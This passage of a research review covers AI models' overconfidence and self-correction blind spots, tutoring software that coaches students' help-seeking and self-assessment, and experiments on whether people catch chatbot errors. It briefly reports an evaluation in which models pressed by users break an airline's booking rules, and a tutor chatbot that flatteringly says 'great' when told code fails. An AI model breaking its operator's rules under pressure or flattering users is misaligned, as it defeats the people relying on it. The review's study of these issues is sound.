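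In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 longer software repairs and revised their estimated chance of success after every step. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. By the end, four of the ten models could tell their successes from their failures significantly better than after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

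These models are old, but several newer ones were also overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 harder software tasks. Other copies of each model estimated its chance of success, either before the work began or after reviewing the finished solution.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after review | AUC before the work | AUC after review |
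|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were slightly worse at telling their successes from their failures after reviewing the finished work, although with 100 tasks these differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations had a similar effect on people.

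Kaddour and colleagues also asked reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which made them less overconfident. On one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a failing solution an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer that looked for bugs noticed that data the solution was supposed to add would never reach the output, and gave the solution a 25% chance.

Looking for bugs lowered Claude's confidence by 16 points on failed solutions and 8 points on successful ones. This suggests that Claude's reviewer got better at telling them apart, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount on both, so its reviewer doubted solutions more whether or not they had failed.

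*Blind Spots* (2026) measured models' overconfidence on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the overestimates were 15 and 41 points.

A model may also know which tasks are hard without knowing which of its own attempts have gone wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports results for two small models working through simulated household tasks. Their confidence in the first few steps separated successes from failures with an AUC of about 0.83 across different tasks, but among attempts at the same task, the AUC was 0.61 for one model and 0.46 for the other. Likewise, a chatbot might correctly warn the bookkeeper that depreciation schedules are difficult but be unable to tell whether the one it just produced is wrong.

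### Missing its own errors

Sometimes a model knows enough to correct an error and still leaves it in its answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. When a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model explained that it is 2. When the same statement stood in its own reply, it stopped there without correcting it. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

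1 − (share of own errors corrected / share of the user's errors corrected)

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop from 80% to 28%. The average blind spot of 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Tsui traces the problem to training data, because the examples that teach models to answer questions are mostly polished and contain hardly any corrections. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models, which learn from examples full of such corrections, had little or no blind spot. Some were better at correcting their own errors than the user's.

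Pasting ChatGPT's answer into a new conversation and pretending that a colleague wrote it would probably help the bookkeeper catch some errors, but far fewer than one would expect from the 64.5% figure, because that figure comes from errors that Tsui planted. In a separate test, he took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and when he presented them as somebody else's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may be unable to recognise some of the rest, whoever is said to have made them.

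Two later papers support this caution. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that presenting a model's claim as somebody else's works better than telling the model to distrust itself. This method helped most with models that were poor at finding errors when asked to check, and helped little with models that already found them. The experiments used only 30 cases per setting and assumed somebody had already located the faulty step, which a user usually can't do.

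*FoE* (2026) examined the written working of reasoning models and found that reflection removed very few of their errors. In some cases a model reworded a step but kept the same faulty logic. Tsui's result for reasoning models is compatible with this, since a planted error may be easier to recognise than one that came from the model's own misunderstanding.

Models readily explain an error once someone points it out. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to match answers to authors of different ages, then were told the correct matches and explained their reasoning. They attributed their errors to the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model used words such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, apparently to criticise its own reasoning. The study did not test whether the models did better afterwards, so the explanations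 are not evidence that they would avoid the same mistake.

### Where self-knowledge does appear

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models attempt 38 tasks and rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On average, the best single rating for each model had an AUC 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence. The researchers identified the best rating after seeing the results, so someone choosing in advance would gain less. Still, the bookkeeper could reasonably ask ChatGPT how much effort an answer took as well as how sure it is.

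In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. One method rewarded a model whenever its decision matched its measured ability, and a Qwen model trained this way made the right decision on 87.8% of mathematics questions.

A second version of the same model learned by copying explanations from a stronger model. It chose to attempt 82.4% of the questions and could solve 81.8%, so on average its confidence closely matched its ability. But only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a question were right, and it would have scored slightly higher by attempting them all.

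This kind of training can change the ability that the model is learning to judge, so Yang and colleagues tested every model again afterwards. The models trained with rewards solved about as many problems as before, and the 87.8% refers to their ability after training.

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four existing models, training them further on a small set of examples that recorded each model's own tendency to answer yes. All four became better at predicting this tendency, but the training also changed it. Suppose a model says yes to 83 out of 100 questions of a certain type and learns this figure from its training examples. If the training lowers its real rate to 70, the figure it learned describes the model as it was before training. In the experiment, the tendency shifted by about 27 percentage points in Llama and 5 in Gemma, a Google model. The improvement in self-prediction also did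 not carry over broadly to other behaviours. A chatbot that a company updates often could also describe an earlier version of itself.

Other researchers have reported more direct forms of self-knowledge. According to Blandfort and Pawar, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own next response, such as its second word, and took the models' success as evidence that they have privileged access to themselves. Anthropic has reported that models have some awareness of their internal activity, and that more capable models have more of it. Both results concern a model's processing of a single prompt. But a model's weak point is a pattern across many responses, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single response contains a representation of that pattern for the model to report.

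### General advice and records of failures

General advice can help the bookkeeper even if ChatGPT has little information about itself, because models often fail at the same things. In the evaluation of accuracy by subject, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, and the other models' results predicted a model's accuracy at 0.83. If tests show that most chatbots do poorly in some area of tax law, hers probably does too.

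She should still prefer test results to a chatbot's summary of what AI finds difficult. Blandfort and Pawar described a subject to models and asked how accurate AI agents in general would be on it. The answers had a correlation of only 0.10 with the tested model's accuracy. But these questions were about fine differences between subjects, and broad warnings, such as advice to check references, may be more reliable.

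General advice helps much less where models differ. In one evaluation, a model plays an airline's customer service agent while a user presses it to make bookings that the airline's rules forbid. About 97% of the reliable variation in when models broke the rules was specific to the model. Neither other models' results (−0.09) nor the model's own forecast from a description (0.01) predicted when a given model would break them. Each model faced only seven situations in the final test, so these figures are rough. But a company that wanted to warn its staff about such an agent would have to test that agent itself.

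Once a company has such results, it does not need the model to interpret them. Claude Sonnet 4 made better predictions from the models' past results than the models made about themselves. When Blandfort and Pawar had six models read one another's records, the models did no better with their own records than with another model's. The value of a lesson that a model writes from a list of its wrong answers therefore comes from the list, and another model or a person could write the lesson too. Even a good record predicted untested situations only moderately well, so the lesson can be specific only about the kinds of task that somebody has tested.

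## Classroom studies: tutoring software that taught students to use its help and judge themselves

A lesson about a chatbot is useful only if people use the chatbot differently afterwards. In 2005 and 2006, researchers ran early tests of whether software can bring about such a change, using a program that coached students on how to use the hints in their geometry software. The program is the closest precedent for a model that teaches people how to use it.

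### Coaching students on the software's own hints

The students used the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, a tutoring system found in hundreds of American schools. It marks each step of a solution right or wrong and gives hints on request. The early levels of hints explain which principle applies and why, and the last level more or less gives the answer. Students can also look up theorems in a glossary.

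Many students used the hints only to get the answer. They spent less than a second on 68% of the hint levels before the last, too little time to read them. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues report in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning* that students who asked for a hint went on to the final level 82% of the time. Other students needed help but didn't ask for it. After several errors in a row on one step, students were more likely to try again than to request a hint.

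Roll, Aleven and colleagues built the Help Tutor to correct both habits and describe it in *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*. It ran inside the geometry software and compared each of the student's actions with a model of about 80 rules. Some rules described sensible ways of seeking help and others described common mistakes. According to the model, students should take time to read problems and hints, and ask for help when a step is unfamiliar, when they don't know what to do, or when they can't fix an error.

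The developers wrote the rules by hand and corrected them using records of what students did. An early version required students to take their time before every step. The records showed that students who answered quickly on steps they had already mastered tended to learn more, so the developers changed the rule to allow quick answers on those steps.

When a student broke a rule, the Help Tutor displayed a message, such as a suggestion to ask for a hint because "this step might be a bit difficult for you" or a warning that hurrying now could lead to errors later. The tutor never displayed praise when students used help well, which Koedinger and colleagues thought unfortunate in retrospect.

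The developers ran two classroom studies comparing students who had the Help Tutor with students who had only the ordinary geometry software. In the first study, the model classed 17% of students' actions as mistakes in seeking help, and students who made more of these mistakes learned less geometry (correlation −0.42). The second study added self-assessment exercises and a short classroom lesson with videos of good and bad ways to use hints. In both studies, students used the hints more sensibly while the Help Tutor was running.

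*Improving students’ help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) reports that the improvement in the second study, of 67 students, lasted through the following month, when the software no longer commented on their use of help. During that month, the coached students read a hint for an average of 12 seconds before asking for the next one, compared with 8 seconds for the others. They also tended to stop at an earlier hint level, though this difference could be due to chance.

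So software can change how people use it, and the change can outlast the coaching. The cause is less clear, because the classroom lesson or the self-assessment exercises may have contributed as much as the Help Tutor. The researchers also assigned whole classes to each version, so differences between the classes could explain some of the result.

The new habits didn't carry over to the written tests. Some questions came with optional hints, and the coached students used these no better than the others did. In the second study they gave better answers to questions about what a student should do in an imagined situation, so they had learned the principles but didn't apply them. Even inside the software, the coached students made no better choices in their first action on a new step, before the Help Tutor had commented. Koedinger and colleagues suspect that students were mostly complying with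 the messages.

### Why geometry scores did not improve

The coached students learned no more geometry than the others in either study. Roll and colleagues first consider whether the Help Tutor corrected the wrong habits, but the habits it corrected were associated with poor learning. The improvement in habits may also have been too small to affect test scores, but then they would have expected at least a slight advantage for the coached students, and the scores were nearly equal.

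They find two other explanations more plausible. Students who don't care about geometry may both misuse hints and learn little, and slowing them down does not make them care. Students can also read a hint slowly without learning from it. The Help Tutor checked how long a hint stayed on the screen but had no data on what the student did with it.

A chatbot user could improve in the same superficial way. A company can train its staff to open every source a chatbot cites, and its records will show that they do. But the staff could still miss that a source doesn't support the chatbot's claim.

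An earlier experiment with the same geometry software suggests that making students think about the content helps. One group had to name the theorem behind every step, and the software marked these explanations right or wrong. Explaining took so much time that they solved only half as many steps as a group that gave no explanations. They still did as well as the other group on ordinary problems, and better on problems that gave too little information to work out an answer, where students who judge angles by appearance tend to go wrong. The feedback seems to have been important, because students mostly ignored another version's requests for explanations in their own words, which it did not mark.

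Students also disliked being corrected. In interviews, they often agreed with the Help Tutor's messages but did not value them. They disliked Scooter the Tutor, an animated character that looked angry when a student guessed systematically or clicked through hints to get answers. Observers saw 33% of students doing this without Scooter and 18% with it. That difference could be due to chance, and Scooter did not raise learning overall.

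These habits also depend heavily on the task. Over a year of middle-school mathematics, differences between lessons accounted for 55% of the variation in how much students exploited the software in this way, while differences between students accounted for 16%. If chatbot users are similar, a bookkeeper who carefully checks the invoices ChatGPT writes may still accept its contract summaries without reading the contracts.

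### Predicting one's own success

Students can use hints well only if they recognise when they need one, so the second study included the Self-Assessment Tutor. Students spent about a tenth of their time on it, preparing for each new section of the geometry course. They predicted whether they could solve a problem, tried to solve it, compared the result with their prediction, and then predicted how they would do on similar problems.

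The researchers measured the accuracy of these predictions in a study with 84 students. On problems that students solved, accuracy rose from 77% in the first section to 88% in the second. On problems that they failed, it was 37%, 40% and 39% in the three sections, so students kept expecting to solve about six in ten of the problems they failed.

When students predicted success and then failed, the exercise asked them to compare the result with their prediction. They still left 77% of these overconfident predictions unrevised, again predicting that they would succeed on the next similar problem.

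A general increase in confidence can't fully explain the rise in accuracy on solved problems, because it would also have made students' predictions about failed problems less accurate. But this analysis had no control group, and the sections covered different material, so students might have improved just as much without the Self-Assessment Tutor.

This pattern would be bad for someone supervising a model. A user who improved only at recognising right answers would waste less time on unnecessary checks but would still accept most of the wrong answers.

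### When feedback improves self-judgement

The Self-Assessment Tutor showed students whether they had succeeded, but other systems also explain what went wrong. A system at a German university gives what its designers call guiding feedback on mathematics problems. When an answer is wrong, algebra software tests whether a common mistake would have produced it. If so, the system identifies the mistake; otherwise, it offers to take the student through the problem in smaller steps until the error appears. In one problem about airline passengers, a student calculates the variance, a measure of spread, with the formula for a single yes-or-no event. The system identifies this error and gives the formula for a series of such events.

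Razeghpour (2026) summarises an experiment with 64 students that compared guiding feedback with a written explanation of how to solve the problem. Both groups had to find the final answer themselves. The students who received guiding feedback improved more in performance, confidence and calibration.

A larger study, *Effects of guiding feedback on students’ performance, calibration, and self-efficacy* (Razeghpour and Rolka, 2026), followed the system in an ordinary statistics course and analysed data from 196 engineering students. Students could choose whether to complete practice tasks with guiding feedback before five assignments, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 8 before each one. The researchers converted scores to the same scale and subtracted them from the confidence ratings, so a positive result means students overestimated themselves.

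| Practice tasks completed | Students | Assignment score (0 to 1) | Confidence (1 to 8) | Overestimation (−7 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 31 | 0.28 | 4.67 | 1.92 |
| 2–3 | 33 | 0.34 | 4.84 | 1.44 |
| 4–5 | 132 | 0.61 | 5.21 | −0.21 |

Students who had practised most were much better calibrated. But students chose how much to practise, and weaker or overconfident ones may have skipped the tasks because they disliked mathematics or thought they didn't need the practice. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the difference is due to the feedback.

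The students who practised most were well calibrated mainly because their work was good enough to justify their confidence. The table shows that the three groups were about equally confident, and the small differences could be chance. Between the first group and the last, scores differed by the equivalent of about 2.3 points on the eight-point scale, while confidence differed by about 0.5.

A chatbot user can't become calibrated in this way, because her practice doesn't make the chatbot more accurate. If she overestimates its accuracy, her confidence in its answers has to fall. Her discrimination improves only if that confidence falls more for wrong answers than for right ones.

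Medical training shows how difficult this is. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, asked 69 doctors training for general practice to diagnose written cases and rate their confidence. Half then saw the correct diagnosis after each case. This feedback did not improve their calibration, although an earlier study had found that it did on easier cases. On the cases they had diagnosed correctly, the doctors with feedback were less well calibrated than the others, possibly because seeing their mistakes had made them less confident about everything. General warnings about chatbots could also make people less confident in everything a chatbot says, including what is correct.

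Asking learners to judge themselves without telling them how well they did seems even worse. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* reviews experiments with a system that prompts students to assess their understanding as they study. Students were fairly inaccurate and overconfident, especially those who received prompts without feedback.

Some tutoring systems also show students the software's estimate of what they know, for example as bars that fill up as they master each skill. Researchers call this an open learner model. Students can compare the estimate with their own judgement, but it can also replace their judgement, since a student who always looks at the bars has no need to ask herself what she knows.

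A newer system also estimates what students believe about their own knowledge. *Capture-Calibrate-Coach* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify, from students' written reflections, which ideas they thought they understood. A second program inferred their beliefs about ideas they hadn't mentioned, and the system compared both sets of beliefs with test results. It can then tell an overconfident student from one who does equally badly but knows it, and advise them differently. On data from 684 students, the second program's inferences had an AUC of 0.85. The 47 people who tried the feedback mostly liked it. The researchers did not test whether students became better at judging themselves.

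### What happens when the feedback stops

Feedback can also improve people's performance while they receive it but harm it once the feedback stops. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed this in 1984, after reviewing research on how people learn movements. According to their guidance hypothesis, feedback after every attempt steers learners towards the right movement, but they come to rely on it and pay less attention to the sensations that would help them notice an error. Learners who receive feedback less often may therefore do worse during practice but better on a later test without it.

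The same could happen to a bookkeeper whose software flags every mistake as she makes it. Her accounts would be accurate, but she would have little reason to learn to notice when a figure looks wrong. This would not show in her work until she had to do without the software.

Some evidence of this comes from medical training, where a tutoring system called SlideTutor teaches doctors to diagnose disease from tissue samples under a microscope. *Factors Affecting Feeling-of-Knowing in a Medical Intelligent Tutoring System* (El Saadawi, Azevedo and Castine, 2010) reports a test of it with 23 trainees. While they received immediate feedback, they learned more and became better at telling what they knew from what they didn't. When the feedback stopped, they became worse at judging what they knew, and other aids to self-assessment did not prevent the decline. The result is tentative because there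 were so few trainees, but a supervisor would need to keep this ability to judge their own knowledge.

Later research complicates the guidance hypothesis. Koedinger and colleagues cite work by Corbett and Anderson in which immediate feedback sped up learning without worsening results. They also describe an experiment by Mathan and Koedinger (2005) suggesting that what feedback is about can matter more than how soon it comes.

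In that experiment, temporary office workers learned to write formulas in Excel. In one exercise, they had to multiply an hourly wage in one cell by the hours listed in several others. A formula that is correct in the first row can give wrong results when copied down the column, because Excel shifts the reference to the wage along with the reference to the hours. One copied formula gave $6,000 instead of $300. One version of the tutor corrected the formula as soon as the learner typed it. The other waited until she had copied it and the wrong results appeared, then helped her work out why.

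Learners with the second version did better immediately (88% against 79%) and on a test with new kinds of problem a week later (74% against 60%). The guidance hypothesis predicts that delaying feedback would make them do worse at first. Koedinger and colleagues doubt that a delay alone would have helped, and credit the help with reasoning about the error. They also note that the hypothesis came from simpler tasks, mostly movements.

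This version of the tutor comes close to teaching people to supervise, since learners had to explain a wrong result. But the researchers think it improved learners' understanding of the formulas, not their ability to find errors in general. The errors were also easy to see, such as a payment of $6,000 for a few hours' work. A wrong filing date is harder to notice because it looks as plausible as the right one.

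### Teaching a better way to decide

The strongest evidence that software can teach lasting judgement comes from a planning game. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) asked participants to move a spider three steps through a web. Each location hid a gain or a loss, and participants could pay $1 to reveal it before moving. The first step could gain or lose them at most $4, and the last as much as $48. The best strategy is therefore to look at the end points first and, after finding one worth $48, go there without looking at anything else.

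Because participants had to click to get information, the researchers could follow how they made their decisions. The game was small enough for a computer to calculate the value of every possible click, given what the player had already revealed. The tutor scored each click as

loss = value of the best available click − value of the click chosen

After a poor click, the participant had to wait at least two seconds, with longer waits for larger losses. During the wait, the tutor highlighted the locations she should have inspected. If she moved without inspecting any location, she had to wait 42 seconds.

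The researchers randomly assigned other participants to receive feedback only on where they moved, or no feedback. Everyone then took a test without feedback. A score of 0 is equivalent to choosing a path at random, and 100 to using the best known strategy.

| Test | Feedback on how they decided | Feedback on their moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| A longer game, immediately afterwards | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
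| A longer game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| A game with equal stakes at every step, after practice on it | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Participants who had practised with the tutor still did well after it stopped helping them, even a day later, which suggests that they had not come to depend on it. They had learned a simple strategy they could carry out alone. In the first experiment, they began by looking at an end point in 97.7% of test games, compared with 66.1% for participants who had practised without feedback. Telling participants which way they should have moved did not help, probably because it didn't teach them how to choose next time.

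The benefit was much smaller on the road trip, where participants looked up hotel prices to find the cheapest route to a city with an airport. The same strategy worked there, since prices varied most in the airport cities, but participants trained on their decisions did not do significantly better than those trained on their moves. The connection was also easier to make than it would be in real life, because both tasks were part of one session and the researchers asked participants between them how they could apply the lesson to a road trip. Callaway and colleagues therefore regard even this modest benefit as an upper limit on what to expect outside the experiment.

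A further experiment with 417 participants tested the delays and the information about what to do, separately and together. The average score was 75.8 with no feedback, 77.7 with delays alone, 71.8 with information alone, and 87.5 with both. Neither delays alone nor information alone differed significantly from no feedback. Information had no detectable effect unless mistakes also led to a delay, which is discouraging because chatbots teach mainly by giving information. But the information here was only a picture of the better click, with no explanation of why it was better.

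Participants also kept using their new strategy when Callaway and colleagues moved them to a game in which it was not especially effective. The researchers think this problem needs solving before anyone uses such tutors in real life. People taught to supervise a chatbot could likewise keep applying what they learned after an update changes where the model fails.

### Tutors that had the right answers

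All these systems could give good feedback because they had a reliable way to tell right from wrong. The geometry software contained solutions to its problems. The planning tutor calculated the best click from complete rules of the game. The researchers collected common errors from earlier students' answers for the guiding feedback, and professors supervised the work. When a chatbot marks a user's check of the chatbot's own answer, it has no such standard unless somebody supplies one.

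The students were also learning to judge themselves. They had to decide whether they could solve a problem and whether they needed a hint, but they could take the software's reliability for granted. This skill is still of some use to a supervisor. A bookkeeper who realises she knows little about payroll tax also knows she is unlikely to notice ChatGPT's mistakes about it, so she can ask an accountant. But it doesn't help her decide whether a particular answer is wrong.

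The rules that the Help Tutor taught would also need to change for a chatbot. The tutor treated asking for a hint as the right step for a student who was stuck, and reading the hint slowly as a sign of good use. But a chatbot's explanation may be wrong, and a student who reads it carefully may learn the error more thoroughly.

One question on the Help Tutor's written tests asks students what they should do if the software rejects their answer to a problem they know how to solve. They can review their calculations, ask for a hint, or retype the same answer because "the Tutor must have made a mistake". Retyping is a poor choice because the geometry software has the correct solution. ChatGPT can be wrong, but a bookkeeper who had learned the same lesson would recheck her own sums every time its answer differed from hers, and might never suspect that the error was ChatGPT's.

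## Laboratory experiments: whether people catch a model's errors while using it

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how learners cope with a tutor that, unlike the geometry software, is sometimes wrong. They built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make mistakes.

### Planted errors in a statistics course

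The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems on a site resembling an online course and could ask the chatbot for help whenever they liked. Some of its replies contained a factual error that the researchers had written for that topic. Participants could check its replies in an online textbook or with a search engine. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reporting. A comparison group encountered no errors.

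According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, even though they had a textbook and were paid for finding mistakes. Few chatbot users have either advantage. When the learners encountered errors, they solved 25% to 30% of the practice problems correctly, while the comparison group solved 60% to 66%.

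Some learners may have noticed errors without pressing the button. But if many had, they could have looked up the right answer, and their scores should have been closer to the comparison group's. The study was quasi-experimental (the researchers did not assign people to conditions fully at random), so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. They probably don't explain all of it, since the errors were associated with a fall in scores of more than half.

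Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works well for experts. Suppose the chatbot states that extreme values affect the median more than the mean. A statistician would see that this is backwards. But a beginner who has just learned both terms has no belief that the claim would contradict, and one who has confused the two already believes it, so neither has a reason to check the textbook.

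Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Learners who trusted it less reported more of its errors, though they may also have doubted more of its correct replies.

Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Scores fell most among women and among people who knew little statistics beforehand. Tiffany Li, who led the study, suggests that teachers could withhold a chatbot until students have learned the basics. That is difficult when the subject is the chatbot itself, because a new user who asks ChatGPT about its weaknesses doesn't already know them and is unlikely to have a textbook on the model.

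### How often real tutors are wrong

An experiment with planted errors can't show how often learners would meet errors in practice. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked all 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote for 70 students after a mock statistics exam in Munich. They counted anything that might mislead or confuse a first-year student as an error. GPT-4 had the lecturers' solutions and scoring guidelines, yet 7% of its feedback contained an error. The exam took place in January 2024, so the figure is dated.

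Students who had answered wrongly received most of the faulty feedback. Errors appeared in 11.1% of the feedback on incorrect answers, compared with 2.6% of the feedback on correct answers. The students who most needed a good explanation were therefore about four times as likely to get a faulty one, and they were probably also the least able to recognise the fault.

The errors were also concentrated in a few exercises. Thirteen of the 38 exercises had no errors, and two accounted for at least 64 of the 167. In one of these two, GPT-4 kept using a table from earlier exercises after the exam had introduced a new one. In the other, a variable recorded only whether a household had children, and GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. A lecturer who had tried the system on these exercises could have warned students about both errors.

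Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students would easily notice from "silent" ones. Some students received feedback from GPT-4 that 0.3021 euros was wrong because the answer was 30 cents, an irritating but fairly obvious error. When GPT-4 mixed up ranked and unranked categories, its explanation sounded as convincing as a correct one. In an end-of-course survey, 93% of respondents rated the feedback useful.

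Such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring what students learn. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of mathematics feedback in which students considered feedback less useful when it contained more errors, but their learning did not show the same decline.

A more recent audit, in a harder setting, found far more errors. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) recorded 23 German schoolchildren, aged 9 to 13, using Scratch, a programming language made of visual blocks. Each child talked for 45 minutes with a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 that could see the child's screen. Of Gemini's 1,170 spoken turns about the task, 17.0% contained a central factual error and another 19.1% were imprecise or misleading. In turns where the child's program contained a mistake relevant to the conversation, Gemini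 missed it 61.5% of the time.

Gemini had done much better than in the classroom when one of the researchers tested it in a quiet room, missing only 15.7% of mistakes. The researcher had opened each conversation with a clear description of the problem, while the children mostly gave short replies to Gemini's questions, and their most frequent prompt was "yes". The children also used a slightly newer version of the model, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a company that has experts test a chatbot may underestimate how often it will fail beginners.

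Before they started, the children watched a video explaining that their tutor, Gemini, could be wrong. Afterwards, 39.1% still trusted its answers to always be correct. Only 4.4% of their prompts corrected Gemini, and these included objections to its tone or pace. Its manner gave them little reason to doubt it, since it sounded natural in 97.9% of turns and made the next step clear in 95.8%. But one child remarked to someone else in the room that Gemini said "great" when told the program wasn't working.

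Neither audit gives an error rate for current models, because GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 are both very old by now. The two tasks also differ too much for the figures to show a trend. GPT-4 marked written answers and was given the solutions, while Gemini had to follow a child's speech and a changing screen.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

People might catch more errors if chatbots presented their answers differently. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

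Participants then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases they kept the same answer, and in the other three they corrected a wrong one. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that questioning the chatbot raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

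The main experiment had 308 American participants. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question they saw a reply from "Theta", an invented chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared using real chatbots. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. A reply could include an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search elsewhere.

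| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Participants who saw only an answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

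Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by almost 5. They made participants more confident in both cases. They also reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed an error, from about two thirds to 28%.

Showing people sources lowered their acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points. It also raised their acceptance of right answers by 6 points, though that increase by itself could be due to chance. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so a more realistic test is to add sources to an explanation. Doing so lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%.

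Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and the sources might have helped more if they had. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they didn't. But those who opened links may have been more careful people, who might have done better even without them. The links in the experiment were real and relevant, which is not true of everything that chatbots cite.

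Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the example about Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave the country's population as about 213 million out of South America's 430 million, which is roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. People can check a conclusion against the figures below it without knowing anything about South America, so this would be a useful habit to teach.

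However, the contradictions occurred naturally in three replies, and the researchers did not vary them. Those three questions may just have been easier. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether one would also lead people to reject a right answer.

Theta's low accuracy also makes acceptance look worse than it would with most chatbots. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 out of 100 such questions right, and users accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the last row of the table. They would reject about 18 right answers and accept about 8 wrong ones, making about 26 mistakes. If they had accepted everything, they would have made 10. In practice, people might well trust a more accurate chatbot more.

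Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two other changes in a second quasi-experiment. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, perhaps because a contradiction is easier to see in a few sentences than in a long explanation, but learners did not consult other resources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Learners can't use uncertainty expressed in every reply to decide which replies to check, so they may just use the chatbot less. Li and colleagues advise designers to find ways to keep such learners engaged.

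### People who know the subject

Engineering students did much better at rejecting wrong answers in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026). The 38 students read four short solutions that GPT-5.1 had written to physics problems, two of which were wrong. They said whether each solution was correct and how confident they were.

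Students accepted 7.9% of the wrong solutions but rejected 21.1% of the right ones, so underreliance was the more common mistake. Their confidence was generally similar for good and bad judgements, and some were highly confident when they accepted a wrong solution.

All these students had taken a relevant course or were taking one. Their only task was to judge the solutions, whereas the statistics learners were trying to understand new material and had to stop to check a reply. Either difference could explain why the engineers caught more errors. The test included only two wrong solutions, so these errors may also have been easy to spot.

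Students who used AI more frequently were less accurate at judging the solutions (correlation −0.36). Frequent use may weaken people's judgement, or students who find physics hard may use AI more. In the statistics study, by contrast, people with little experience of chatbots reported fewer errors. These two results don't establish whether people learn to catch a chatbot's errors just by using it.

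Deutsch and Oca also gave GPT-5.1 a larger set of physics problems 100 times each. On each of two mechanics questions, it chose the same wrong option every time, so asking again would not have exposed the error.

### Critiques written by a model

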